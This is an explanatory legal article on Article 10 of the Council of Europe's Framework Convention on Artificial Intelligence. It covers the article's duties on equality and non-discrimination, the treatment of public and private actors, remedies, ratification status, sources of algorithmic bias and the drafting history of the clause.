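# Article 10 of the Council of Europe AI Convention: the duty of equality and non-discrimination

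## What is Article 10, and whom does it bind?

Article 10 is the equality and non-discrimination clause of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS No. 225, "the Convention"), a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States that join must take measures so that the making and use of AI systems respect equality and the ban on discrimination, and must work against existing inequalities. The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). As of December 2026, it is not in force, so Article 10 does not yet bind anyone as treaty law.

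The Council of Europe is an international organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. Its purpose, according to Eunews, is to promote democracy and human rights. It is separate from the European Union, which makes its own laws, but all 27 EU members also belong to the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe works largely through treaties. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights applies.

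States outside the Council of Europe can also join the Convention. Eleven of them, including Canada, Japan and the United States, took part in the negotiations, according to the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024). This official commentary, published with the Convention, helps readers understand it but is not an authoritative interpretation.

### The two paragraphs

The Convention has 36 articles in eight chapters. Article 10 is in Chapter III, which sets out principles that also cover human dignity, transparency, accountability, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Each Party must apply these principles in a way that suits its own legal system. A Party is a state, or the European Union, that has ratified the Convention and for which it is in force; a signatory has only signed. The Explanatory Report says the drafters kept the chapter general so that states could apply it flexibly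 as circumstances change.

Paragraph 1 of Article 10 requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures with a view to ensuring that AI activities "respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination". In paragraph 2, Parties also commit to measures for "overcoming inequalities", with the goal of "fair, just and equitable outcomes". Both paragraphs refer to the human rights law that already applies to the Party.

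Both also cover "activities within the lifecycle" of an AI system, meaning everything from planning and data collection through testing and deployment to monitoring and retirement. The article therefore applies to unrepresentative training data and to the prejudiced use of a tool that works well in itself.

The Convention defines AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output. The drafters contrasted these with simpler software that carries out rules written entirely by people. In *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a study for the Council of Europe, the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis (2025) examines both kinds of system and points out that fixed rules can also discriminate. A benefits calculator that runs on a hand-written formula probably lies outside Article 10, though ordinary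 discrimination law still applies to it.

Article 17 of the Convention is also titled "Non-discrimination", but it governs how Parties carry out the treaty. A Party would breach Article 17 if, for example, it opened its complaints procedure for AI decisions only to people of one ethnic origin.

### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and positive action

The Convention does not define discrimination. Each Party takes the meaning from the international and domestic law that binds it. The details differ between legal systems, but most share a few concepts.

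Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. A recruitment program that subtracts points from every female applicant discriminates directly. Few developers would write such a rule, but a system can learn a similar one. Xenidis gives the example of a selection algorithm that learns from a company's past hiring decisions and keeps favouring men because earlier recruiters did.

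Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants by their years of unbroken employment. The rule is the same for everyone, but it will rank women lower wherever they interrupt their careers to raise children more often than men do. Whether the employer has broken the law then depends on whether unbroken employment matters for the job and whether a less harmful criterion would work as well.

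AI systems are prone to this second problem because they search data for whatever predicts the result, and a harmless-looking item can stand in for a protected characteristic. Lawyers call this proxy discrimination. Austria's public employment service developed a prototype that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work, to help case workers decide who should receive support. Researchers cited by Xenidis found that it discriminated against groups including single mothers and people with a migration background.

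Positive action covers measures that favour or support a disadvantaged group in order to reduce an existing inequality. For example, an employment service could use much the same kind of prediction to identify single mothers with poor job prospects and then reserve extra training places for them. Correcting a faulty model by removing an unjustified criterion is different, because it benefits everyone the criterion held back and gives nobody a preference.

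These concepts reflect two ideas of equality. For example, a bank's model might apply the same credit threshold to all customers but approve 70 of every 100 men and 50 of every 100 women. In a formal sense, the bank treats everyone equally. A policy concerned with outcomes would involve finding the cause of this 20-point gap, which might be women's lower past earnings or more limited credit records. It need not aim for identical approval rates, and paragraph 2 refers to "fair, just and equitable" outcomes rather than "equal" ones.

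According to the Explanatory Report, Article 10 should do more than forbid less favourable treatment that lacks an objective and reasonable justification. Parties also undertake to overcome "structural and historical inequalities", as far as their human rights obligations permit. This limit matters in practice because positive action itself treats people differently, and states disagree about how much of it the law should allow.

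### Public authorities and private companies

Article 10 binds the Parties to the Convention. A company acquires duties only through the laws or other measures a Party adopts, and how far those measures must go depends on who uses the AI system and on whose behalf.

Article 3 limits the Convention to activities that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Within that scope, Parties must apply the whole Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on the authorities' behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" broadly, to include bodies at every level from the municipal to the supranational and private persons who exercise official powers. For example, Article 10 still applies when a city buys a fraud-detection model for its welfare office and has a contractor do the work.

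For all other private actors the duty is looser. A Party must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities in a manner that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose, and it must declare how it will do so. It has two options:

- apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors, which brings in Article 10 along with the provisions on remedies and risk assessment;
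- take "other appropriate measures".

This choice matters because private employers, banks and insurers make many of the decisions in which discrimination does most harm. Under the Chapters II to VI option, Article 10 covers a private employer's hiring software just as it covers a ministry's. Under the other option, the Party must still address the risk but need not apply Article 10 itself. The Explanatory Report confirms that new legislation is not always necessary and that administrative or even voluntary measures can suffice. A Party may not use this flexibility to cut back its existing international human rights obligations. The drafters expected states that chose the looser option to develop their approach over time, and a Party may amend its declaration whenever it wants.

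As of 23 October 2026, the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) lists only three declarations on private actors. Norway and the European Union will both apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, the EU through the AI Act, its general law on AI systems. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any. The remaining 18 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States, can still choose when they ratify.

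The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) also refers to a responsibility of private-sector actors to promote equality and respect the prohibition of discrimination. The Committee of Ministers adopted this guidance on equality and AI on 4 March 2026. It is not binding, and it does not remove the choice that Article 3 gives to Parties.

### Security, defence and research

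Article 3 also takes some activities out of the Convention, wholly or in part.

The Convention does not cover national defence. A Party also "shall not be required" to apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law. The Convention covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. This matters for Article 10 because, as Xenidis notes, research has found discriminatory bias in face recognition technologies. The article applies to a police force that uses face recognition to look for burglars, but it may not apply to an intelligence service that uses the same product against foreign spies.

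Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A trial on real job applicants could well fall outside the exemption. Once a system becomes available for use, it must in principle comply with the Convention, and the Explanatory Report extends this requirement to its design and development, so a developer cannot defend a skewed data set on the ground that the team chose it at the research stage.

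A state that ratifies the Convention cannot opt out of Article 10 or add its own exceptions. The Convention permits only one reservation, which lets a federal state adjust its obligations to the division of powers between its central and regional governments, provided that the central government remains bound.

### Remedies, oversight and the absence of a court

Most of the checking happens at the national level. Article 14 requires each Party to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI activities, to the extent that its international obligations require them. To support these remedies, Parties must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority.

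The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which broke in 2021, showed why people need such information. An algorithm had been used to predict fraud among benefit recipients, and Xenidis recounts that people whom the authorities had wrongly accused found it hard to learn why the system had flagged them, let alone to challenge the result. Article 14 covers this kind of case, but its information duties apply only where a system could "significantly affect" human rights, and people have a right to enough information to contest a decision only if the system made or "substantially informed" it. Each Party decides what those thresholds mean, consistently with its human rights obligations.

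Under Article 26 each Party must also set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance. The body must act independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A state can give the job to an existing institution, such as an equality body (a public institution that promotes equal treatment and often assists victims of discrimination) or a data protection authority. The required independence is functional, and the Explanatory Report accepts that an oversight body might even sit inside a government department, so how separate it is from the officials it supervises will vary from state to state.

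International supervision is lighter. Within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, each Party must report on what it has done to apply the Convention to public and private actors. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of the Parties' representatives and decides the format of the reports. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes. Its recommendations are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith.

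No international court or committee hears individual complaints under the AI Convention. Its final clauses provide only for disputes between Parties, which must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A jobseeker who believes that a public agency's algorithm discriminated against her could not bring a claim under Article 10 to the European Court of Human Rights. But the AI Convention leaves existing rights untouched, so she might still be able to bring the same facts before that court under the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, if her state is bound by that treaty and she has tried the national courts first.

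### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period.

Albania became the Convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, five are non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and one is the European Union.

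There are far fewer ratifications. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and on 23 October Overheid.nl still listed no other. The Union's ratification counts as one of the five required, but the Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications then outstanding had to come from member states. Even if all four had arrived the next day, the Convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

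## What must a state do to comply with Article 10?

Article 10 leaves each Party largely free to choose its measures against discrimination and inequality. How much a Party must do depends mainly on the human rights law that already binds it.

### Paragraph 1: equality and the ban on discrimination

Paragraph 1 requires each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the drafters chose these words so that a Party could rely on laws and other measures it already had. A general equality act that never mentions AI can therefore count, as can official guidance, administrative procedures and court decisions.

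However, a Party cannot assume that its existing law is sufficient. The drafters expected each Party first to assess the risks in particular settings, such as welfare, credit, recruitment and policing, and then to decide whether to keep its rules, enforce them better or add to them. Suppose a country's equality act lets rejected applicants sue only if they can name the criterion that counted against them. That rule may work when a recruiter made the decision but fail when nobody outside the software company knows how a program ranked the applicants. The country would then have reason to change its procedure, even if its definition of discrimination needs no amendment.

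The measures must also match the severity and probability of the harm. A Party can set stricter requirements for a system that assesses asylum claims than for one that answers questions about library opening hours.

The next phrase, "with a view to ensuring", is softer than the wording of Articles 8 and 9, which require measures "to ensure" transparency, oversight and accountability. It describes the aim of the measures, not a guaranteed result. One discriminatory hiring tool would not by itself prove that the state had breached Article 10, because the state might have taken suitable steps to prevent and correct such cases. The equally authentic French text (Council of Europe, 2024) supports this reading. It uses "visant à garantir" here, as it does for "seek to ensure" in Article 5.

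Article 10's softer wording probably makes little practical difference, because Article 4 requires measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with a Party's human rights obligations, which include the ban on discrimination. Even a duty "to ensure" does not make a state answerable for every harm. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) explains that a breach of human rights law depends on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, whether its action could have made a difference, and whether it was reasonable to expect that action.

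Paragraph 1 ends with a reference to "applicable international and domestic law". The drafters listed the main treaties they had in mind:

- At the global level, they named the two United Nations covenants of 1966, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, together with the UN conventions on racial discrimination, discrimination against women, the rights of the child and the rights of persons with disabilities.
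- For Europe, they named Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and its Protocol No. 12, the European Social Charter, the treaties on national minorities and on violence against women, and EU law.
- For the Americas, they named Article 24 of the American Convention on Human Rights and newer treaties on racism, disability and older persons.

No state is bound by all of these treaties, so the duty varies from state to state. Article 14 of the European Convention, for example, forbids discrimination only in the enjoyment of the other rights in that treaty, while Protocol No. 12 extends the ban to any right set out in law. The treaties also list different protected characteristics, although most of the lists are open-ended.

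Domestic law can raise this standard but not lower it. According to the Explanatory Report, the Convention's references to domestic law matter only where that law protects human rights better than international law. For example, a Party could not defend a discriminatory welfare algorithm by citing a national statute that permits it.

### The United States as an example

The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it. If it did ratify, its duty under Article 10 would rest on fewer treaties than that of a typical European state, because it is a party to the UN treaties on civil and political rights and on racial discrimination, but not to those on economic and social rights, women, children or disability.

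US domestic law therefore matters a great deal, and its rules on "disparate impact", roughly what Europeans call indirect discrimination, are in dispute. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing these rules and set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and jobseekers can still sue an employer whose software screens out one group without good reason. That law would remain part of the "domestic law" to which Article 10 refers. The order has more effect on programmes that receive federal money, where the ban on racial disparate impact came from agency regulations. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under those regulations. If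 the agencies repeal them or stop enforcing them, a patient disadvantaged by a hospital's algorithm may have no federal remedy for disparate impact.

If the United States were a Party, critics could argue that a government does not "maintain" a measure if it keeps the measure in law but stops enforcing it. The government could answer that Article 10 lets each Party choose its measures and that the ban on intentional discrimination remains. The critics' case would be stronger for race than for sex, because the UN convention on racial discrimination covers distinctions that have the "purpose or effect" of impairing equal rights. The UN convention on women contains a similar definition, but the United States never ratified it. The UN Human Rights Committee reads the covenant on civil and political rights as covering discriminatory effects, but its interpretations are not binding.

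### Paragraph 2: overcoming inequalities

In paragraph 2 each Party "undertakes" to adopt or maintain measures aimed at overcoming inequalities. This verb expresses an obligation, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice interpreted it in the Genocide Convention as a formal promise that binds the state. Article 13 of the AI Convention uses weaker language and only calls upon Parties to enable controlled environments for testing AI.

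Article 10 requires measures "aimed at" overcoming inequalities, so a Party that makes a serious attempt and falls short has not necessarily breached it. The Convention does not define "fair, just and equitable outcomes" or set a statistical test for them. If an employment service's software recommends training to men more often than to women, the service need not close the gap by a fixed date, but the state should have some measure in place that would lead the service to look for an unfair cause and deal with any it finds. The drafters added that the views of those affected should inform such work where appropriate.

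The French text differs in three ways. Its verb is "supprimer", to remove or abolish, which is stronger than "overcoming". It also refers to inequalities *in* AI activities, whereas the English text requires measures "in relation to" those activities. The English wording more easily covers a programme that uses AI to find and help children who are falling behind at school for reasons unrelated to AI, while the French wording fits better with correcting an AI system that serves some children worse than others. Finally, the French text uses "impartiaux" for "fair", which suggests even-handed treatment more than a change in who gets what. When two authentic texts diverge, the general law of treaties favours the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. Measures against inequalities that AI systems cause or worsen satisfy both versions.

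The clause that ties paragraph 2 to a Party's human rights obligations matters most for positive action. A state whose constitution forbids racial preferences need not introduce them to comply with Article 10. It could instead pay for better data on minority patients or require developers to drop criteria that exclude people without good reason. The same clause could require some Parties to do more. The UN convention on racial discrimination requires special measures for disadvantaged racial groups "when the circumstances so warrant", and a Party to both treaties would have to consider whether AI has created such circumstances.

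### A restatement of existing law, or a duty to act?

Lawyers can read Article 10 as a reminder that existing equality law also applies to AI, or as a duty to do more. The Explanatory Report supports both readings.

The argument that Article 10 only restates existing obligations rests on what the drafters wrote. They said that no provision of the Convention "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations", and repeated the point in their commentary on Article 17. Because national legal systems differ so much, they also worded Article 10(2) so that a Party can comply by applying its existing frameworks to AI. Stoyanova observes that the Convention's non-discrimination provisions "do not add further specificities". On this reading, a state already complies with Article 10 if it has a sound equality act and courts willing to apply it to algorithms.

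The opposing case starts from the article's structure. Paragraph 1 already covers the existing ban on discrimination, so paragraph 2 would have no effect if it only repeated that ban, and lawyers generally avoid interpreting treaties that way. The drafters also wanted to go beyond a ban on less favourable treatment, which supports reading paragraph 2 as adding something. Stoyanova reads it as implicitly addressing structural discrimination, meaning disadvantage that comes from how institutions and society work rather than from one person's decision. She also argues that the Convention's abstract wording does not necessarily make its obligations weaker.

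Suppose a state's employment service uses software that steers single mothers away from expensive training. The state has a good equality act, but no authority has examined the software and no jobseeker has complained. If Article 10 only restates existing obligations, the state can wait for a complaint. If it imposes a duty to act, the state needs some measure to look for the problem and try to reduce it.

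The second reading is more convincing, though the duty is modest. The drafters denied creating new *human rights* obligations, but in the same paragraph they said Chapters II to VI contain "legally binding obligations" that help Parties put existing rights into effect. A treaty can leave people's rights unchanged and still require the state to do more to protect them. A Party should therefore be able to point to at least one measure that addresses inequality in connection with AI. The measure may be one that already exists, and Article 10 doesn't set a minimum for how much it costs or how well it works.

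Article 10 could also matter indirectly, because the European Court of Human Rights often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. When Stoyanova wrote, the Court had not yet decided a case about harm from an AI system, and she suggests that Article 10 could help non-discrimination law develop in this area.

### The sources of bias that states must consider

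The Explanatory Report is more concrete about the problems than about the remedies. Parties must consider regulatory, technical or other solutions to the different ways in which bias enters AI systems. The drafters named five, illustrated here with invented examples:

- **The developers' own assumptions.** A team that pictures a good manager as forceful designs an interview tool that rewards loud, fast speech.
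- **The underlying model.** A company builds its CV screener on a general language model that already associates nursing with women and engineering with men.
- **The data.** A hospital trains a skin cancer detector mainly on pictures of light skin, or tests it against a benchmark with the same gap. Bias can also arise when developers combine groups that differ, such as all residents born abroad.
- **Use in the real world.** Police send more patrols to a district because a system predicts crime there, record more offences as a result and feed the new records back into the system. Malicious users can also introduce bias deliberately.
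- **The people who rely on the output.** A benefits officer accepts a high fraud score although the claimant's documents show that nothing is wrong.

The item on data mentions data sets that are "accurate or not sufficiently representative", where "accurate" appears to be a misprint for "inaccurate". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the text from the Committee of Ministers' session of 17 May 2024, has the same word. The apparent misprint matters little, because accurate data can also cause discrimination, as in the earlier example of a system that learns from a company's past hiring.

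The drafters also distinguished technical bias from social bias. Technical bias arises in the machine learning itself and is not present in the data. For example, a developer might train a model on correct records of 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, in line with their shares of the population. If the model is wrong about 4% of the majority and 30% of the minority, it makes 66 errors in 1,000 cases, and its high overall accuracy of 93.4% obscures the minority's much higher error rate.

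Social bias is a failure to account for past or present inequality in society. A health insurer might use patients' past medical spending to predict how much care they need. If one ethnic group has spent less because it had poorer access to doctors, the model will underestimate how ill its members are, even if it predicts spending perfectly. A technical test of accuracy would not reveal this error, so someone has to consider whether spending is the right thing to predict.

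### How Articles 16 and 17 fit in

Article 16 provides the main method for finding such problems. It requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, taking into account the principles in Chapter III, including Article 10. The Explanatory Report describes these duties as one of the key tools for putting the Convention's principles into practice.

Before first using hiring software, a public employer might compare the tool's results for different groups of applicants, consider how serious and how reversible an error would be, and consult people the tool might affect. It would record the risks and its response to them, monitor the results in use, and test the tool again after any significant modification. If a problem proves too serious to fix, the state must consider whether to ban or suspend that kind of use.

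This helps because victims of algorithmic discrimination often do not know about it. A rejected applicant cannot see the thousands of other decisions that the employer can. But Article 16 leaves Parties considerable freedom. They may limit detailed assessments to certain categories of system, adjust the paperwork to what smaller companies can manage, and require testing only "where appropriate".

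Article 17, on how Parties carry out the treaty, can overlap with Article 10. If a state required developers to check hiring tools for bias against women but, without good reason, not for bias against ethnic minorities, it could face an objection under both articles. Article 10 covers the unequal treatment the tools might cause, while Article 17 covers the state's unequal protection against that treatment.

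### The 2026 Recommendation

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026) (the "2026 Recommendation") gives states more detailed guidance. Many of its proposals deal with the problem that a person who suspects discrimination by an AI system usually lacks the information to prove it.

The Committee of Ministers wants states to require AI providers and users to document their systems and tell affected people what part AI played in a decision. Providers and users should also have to make information about the decision criteria and training data available to the authorities and, where appropriate, to those affected. States should contribute to public registers of systems that significantly affect human rights, or consider creating them.

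States should apply their existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including rules that shift the burden of proof. Suppose a woman shows that a bank's system rejects women far more often than men, and the bank unlawfully refuses to disclose how the system works. Under such a rule, the court could presume discrimination, and the bank would have to prove otherwise.

The proposals on remedies include accessible proceedings, compensation and effective sanctions. The Committee encourages free legal aid and fast interim decisions in urgent cases, and it suggests that states consider collective claims. States may also consider strict liability, under which a provider or user would have to pay for discriminatory harm even if they were not at fault.

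Equality bodies should have enough money, staff and technical support to deal with AI. Where national law allows, they should be able to receive complaints and go to court, including in their own name. States should also consider giving them the right to obtain information and test systems. An equality body could then test a hiring tool with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, without waiting for a victim to come forward.

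The Committee calls for particular attention to education, justice, policing, elections, employment, social services, housing, welfare, healthcare, migration, banking and insurance. It also mentions positive action and asks states to encourage a more diverse AI workforce. These proposals go further towards the aim of Article 10(2) than a ban on discrimination. They partly reflect a 2023 study. According to the German version of the Recommendation's Explanatory Memorandum, the Council of Europe's *Begründung zur Empfehlung CM/Rec(2026)1 des Ministerkomitees an die Mitgliedstaaten zu Gleichheit* (2026), that study concluded that technical solutions alone cannot overcome discrimination.

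The 2026 Recommendation is only loosely linked to Article 10. It mentions the AI Convention in its preamble but does not name Article 10, and its guidance rests mainly on the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter. The Memorandum describes equality and non-discrimination as general principles of the AI Convention. It also states that the Recommendation uses the AI Convention's terminology but is not an instrument for implementing it, and that the Memorandum's own references to the treaty do not affect the treaty's interpretation.

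Neither document binds states. The Committee of Ministers issued the 2026 Recommendation under its power to make recommendations to member governments, so it is not addressed to Canada, Japan or the United States. The Memorandum has even less standing, because the ministers' deputies adopted the Recommendation but only "took note" of the Memorandum, according to the record of the decision in the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee on Anti-discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI)* (2026). Governments should review their progress regularly and report to the Committee of Ministers. The steering committee also plans to compile promising practices or tools for national use during its 2024–2027 mandate, according to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence* page.

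A Party that followed the 2026 Recommendation closely would have good evidence that it was meeting its duties under Article 10. Ignoring the Recommendation would not in itself breach Article 10, but a Party would still need measures of its own.

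## How did the wording change during the negotiations?

Between June 2022 and May 2024, the negotiators softened the basic duty to respect equality and added a second duty, to work against existing inequalities. They also removed a list of protected characteristics, including sexual orientation and gender identity, from the clause that became Article 17.

### Who negotiated the Convention

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) hosted the negotiations. The member states negotiated with the European Union, represented by the European Commission, and eleven other states. Seven of these were in the Americas (Argentina, Canada, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay), and the other four were Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, 68 people from civil society and industry also took part as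 observers.

The CAI built on a paper about the possible elements of a treaty, which its predecessor, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), adopted in December 2021. CAHAI recommended provisions on equal treatment and non-discrimination, and on gender equality and the rights of vulnerable groups. The Committee of Ministers then told the CAI to draft a framework convention that contained "general common principles" and was "conducive to innovation", which made a detailed equality code unlikely from the start.

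### Six versions of the equality clause

The CAI's chair proposed the first version in the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and revised it in the *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The next text, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), combined new proposals from the chair with wording that the committee had provisionally agreed. The equality clause had an asterisk, which marked it as one of the chair's proposals that the committee had not yet discussed. The *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contained the results of the second reading. The *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) followed the CAI's last plenary meeting in March 2024.

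| Text | Clause | Respect for equality | Action against inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Article 5(3) | Parties "ensure" it | None |
| January 2023 | Article 12 | Parties "ensure" it "in accordance with" domestic law | None |
| July 2023 | Article 9 | Parties take "necessary measures" with a view to ensuring it | Parties are "called upon" to adopt "special measures or policies" |
| December 2023 | Article 9 | Parties "adopt or maintain" measures with a view to ensuring it | Each Party "undertakes to adopt measures" |
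| March 2024 | Article 10 | As in December | Each Party "undertakes to adopt or maintain measures" in relation to AI activities |
| Signed text | Article 10 | As in March, but "within" the AI lifecycle instead of "related to" it | As in March |

The first version required parties to "ensure" that the design, development and application of AI systems respected the principle of equality, including gender equality and the rights of discriminated groups and people in vulnerable situations. The word "ensure" suggests that states had to achieve this result in practice. If a ministry's benefits software had disadvantaged Roma families, the state could not easily have defended itself by pointing to a good equality law. However, the clause did not mention the ban on discrimination.

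In January 2023 the chair added "in accordance with its domestic law" to the clause. This weakened it, because a state with a narrow equality law could have argued that it had no further duty. The same draft's articles on privacy and accountability had no such phrase, so equality had less protection than either.

The July 2023 version dropped the reference to domestic law, but it also no longer required parties to ensure a result, only to take the necessary measures "with a view to" ensuring respect for equality. The chair added non-discrimination and removed the references to discriminated groups and people in vulnerable situations. The preamble of the signed text does mention inequalities experienced by "women and individuals in vulnerable situations", but a preamble can guide interpretation without imposing duties.

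The July draft also introduced the second paragraph. Its aims, "eliminating inequalities" and achieving "fair, just and equal outcomes", were more ambitious than those of the signed text. The draft also referred to "special measures", the term that the UN conventions on racial discrimination and on discrimination against women use for positive action, so the chair was inviting states to consider steps such as reserved training places. States were only "called upon" to act, so a state that declined would not have breached the treaty.

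By December this had changed, and each Party now "undertakes" to adopt measures, which expresses an obligation. This is the most important improvement in the drafting history. The content also became milder, as "special" disappeared, "eliminating" became "overcoming", and "equal" outcomes became "equitable" ones. A Party would have to act, but it could choose better training data over reserved places. States seem to have accepted the firmer verb in return for weaker content, though the drafts do not show whether there was such a bargain or which delegations asked for the changes.

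The December version of paragraph 1 also weakened the duty in some ways and strengthened it in others. Parties could now "maintain" existing measures, and negotiators had dropped the word "necessary". But the paragraph now referred to "the prohibition of discrimination", a firmer phrase than "non-discrimination". It also referred to domestic law again, this time alongside international law, so a state could no longer argue that its own statutes alone set the standard.

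Square brackets marked unsettled wording in the December draft, including in the article on privacy, but neither paragraph of the equality clause contained any. The committee had apparently agreed most of the clause three months before the negotiations ended, although every provision was still open to reservations.

In March 2024, negotiators added the words "or maintain" and a reference to AI activities to paragraph 2. Read literally, the December version required each Party to adopt new measures against inequality in general, even a pay gap unrelated to AI. The words "or maintain" weakened the duty by letting Parties rely on existing measures. The reference to AI activities mostly made explicit a limit that already followed from the Convention's scope.

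The last change, from activities "related to" the AI lifecycle to activities "within" it, does not narrow paragraph 1. The Explanatory Report says that "within" is not a technical term and is not meant to limit the concept of the lifecycle.

### The list of grounds that disappeared

Article 17, which forbids discrimination in how Parties carry out the treaty, began as Article 3 of the 2022 draft. That version banned discrimination on any ground and gave a long list of examples, including sexual orientation, sex, race, religion, age, disability, health and links to a national minority, and ending with "other status". It also covered combinations of grounds, such as discrimination against someone for being a disabled woman.

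The January 2023 draft kept the list of grounds of discrimination. The July draft moved the clause to Article 17 and added gender identity to the list. Unlike the equality clause, the non-discrimination clause had no asterisk, which means the committee had provisionally agreed to it at the first reading. By December the list was gone, and each Party was to implement the Convention "without discrimination on any ground, as provided for in applicable international law". The March 2024 text refers to the Parties' "international human rights obligations" instead of "applicable international law", and the signed text has the same wording.

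The new wording, "any ground", adds little because the old list of grounds was also open-ended. The reference to international obligations matters more because it allows the protected grounds to differ from one Party to another, as the Explanatory Report acknowledges.

The loss is small for a state bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 14 of that treaty mentions neither sexual orientation nor gender identity, but the European Court of Human Rights has held that it covers both. Under the Explanatory Report, readers should take account of such case law.

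The loss could be greater in Parties outside the European system. Suppose one such Party's online complaints service for AI decisions rejects transgender users because their documents do not match. Under the July 2023 text, they could have cited the words "gender identity". Under the signed text, they must show that a treaty binding that state covers gender identity. The state might dispute this, especially if the argument rests on the views of a UN committee, which are not binding.

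The signed text also no longer mentions combined grounds. Existing law may still cover them, but an official would not learn that from Article 17.

### Reactions to the first draft

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains comments from governments, companies, campaign groups and the organisation's own bodies, including its anti-discrimination committee (CDADI) and its Gender Equality Division.

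Sweden welcomed the explicit references to equality and the risk of discrimination in Article 5(3) and its draft commentary. It also welcomed the commentary's mention of a "margin of appreciation", the room for judgement that human rights law leaves to states. Japan listed more than a dozen provisions that it considered too ambitious, but did not include the equality clause. At least two governments that commented in 2022 therefore did not object to the strict word "ensure".

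Switzerland wanted the Convention to build on existing international law, expand it only where necessary, and give states as much leeway as possible in designing national mechanisms. Türkiye, by contrast, found the draft too general for a binding treaty and asked the CAI to use the more specific work that CAHAI's members had already debated at length.

The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI), the Council of Europe's anti-racism body, praised the draft's "broad and open list" of grounds of discrimination. It was also pleased that the draft treated discrimination as a problem for states to remedy and banned some forms of social scoring, in which an AI system rates people to decide whether they can use essential services. The signed Convention contains neither the list nor a ban on any specific use of AI.

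Other commenters wanted the clause to go further. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, proposed adding "digital literacy" to the list of grounds, which would have helped people who cannot easily use online services. Microsoft suggested requiring public bodies to use AI in ways that minimise disparities in outcomes between identified groups. This proposal was closer to the later paragraph 2 than anything in the 2022 equality clause, though there is no evidence that the chair took the idea from Microsoft.

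The negotiators removed one passage that commenters had criticised, a reference in the 2022 preamble to a "proper balance" between human rights and "various economic, security and other interests". Sweden had asked whether human rights should not come first, and the International Commission of Jurists had wanted the passage deleted or rewritten. The January 2023 draft softened it, and by July it was gone. The removal matters for equality because a company or ministry could have cited the passage to defend a discriminatory but profitable system.

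### The dispute over private companies

The sharpest criticism at the end of the negotiations was about who would have to follow the equality clause. The drafts of June 2022 and January 2023 applied to AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out, and the July 2023 draft made no distinction either. ECRI was still dissatisfied in 2022 because the first draft had additional rules for the public sector only, and it was convinced that discrimination in the private sector was "no less frequent nor damaging".

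The December 2023 draft contained three options for the Convention's scope. The first treated public authorities and private actors alike. The second applied the Convention to public authorities and asked Parties only to take "appropriate steps" on private entities. The third covered both but let Parties deal with private-sector risks "progressively". By March 2024 the negotiators had settled on the present system, in which each Party chooses how to deal with private actors.

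According to *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* by Statewatch, a civil liberties group, several delegations said in their comments that the treaty should cover the private sector, but the United Kingdom's 2022 comments did not. Statewatch thought this seemed to match the position of the United States. The British comments were initial views from officials, and the omission is weak evidence that the UK opposed covering the private sector.

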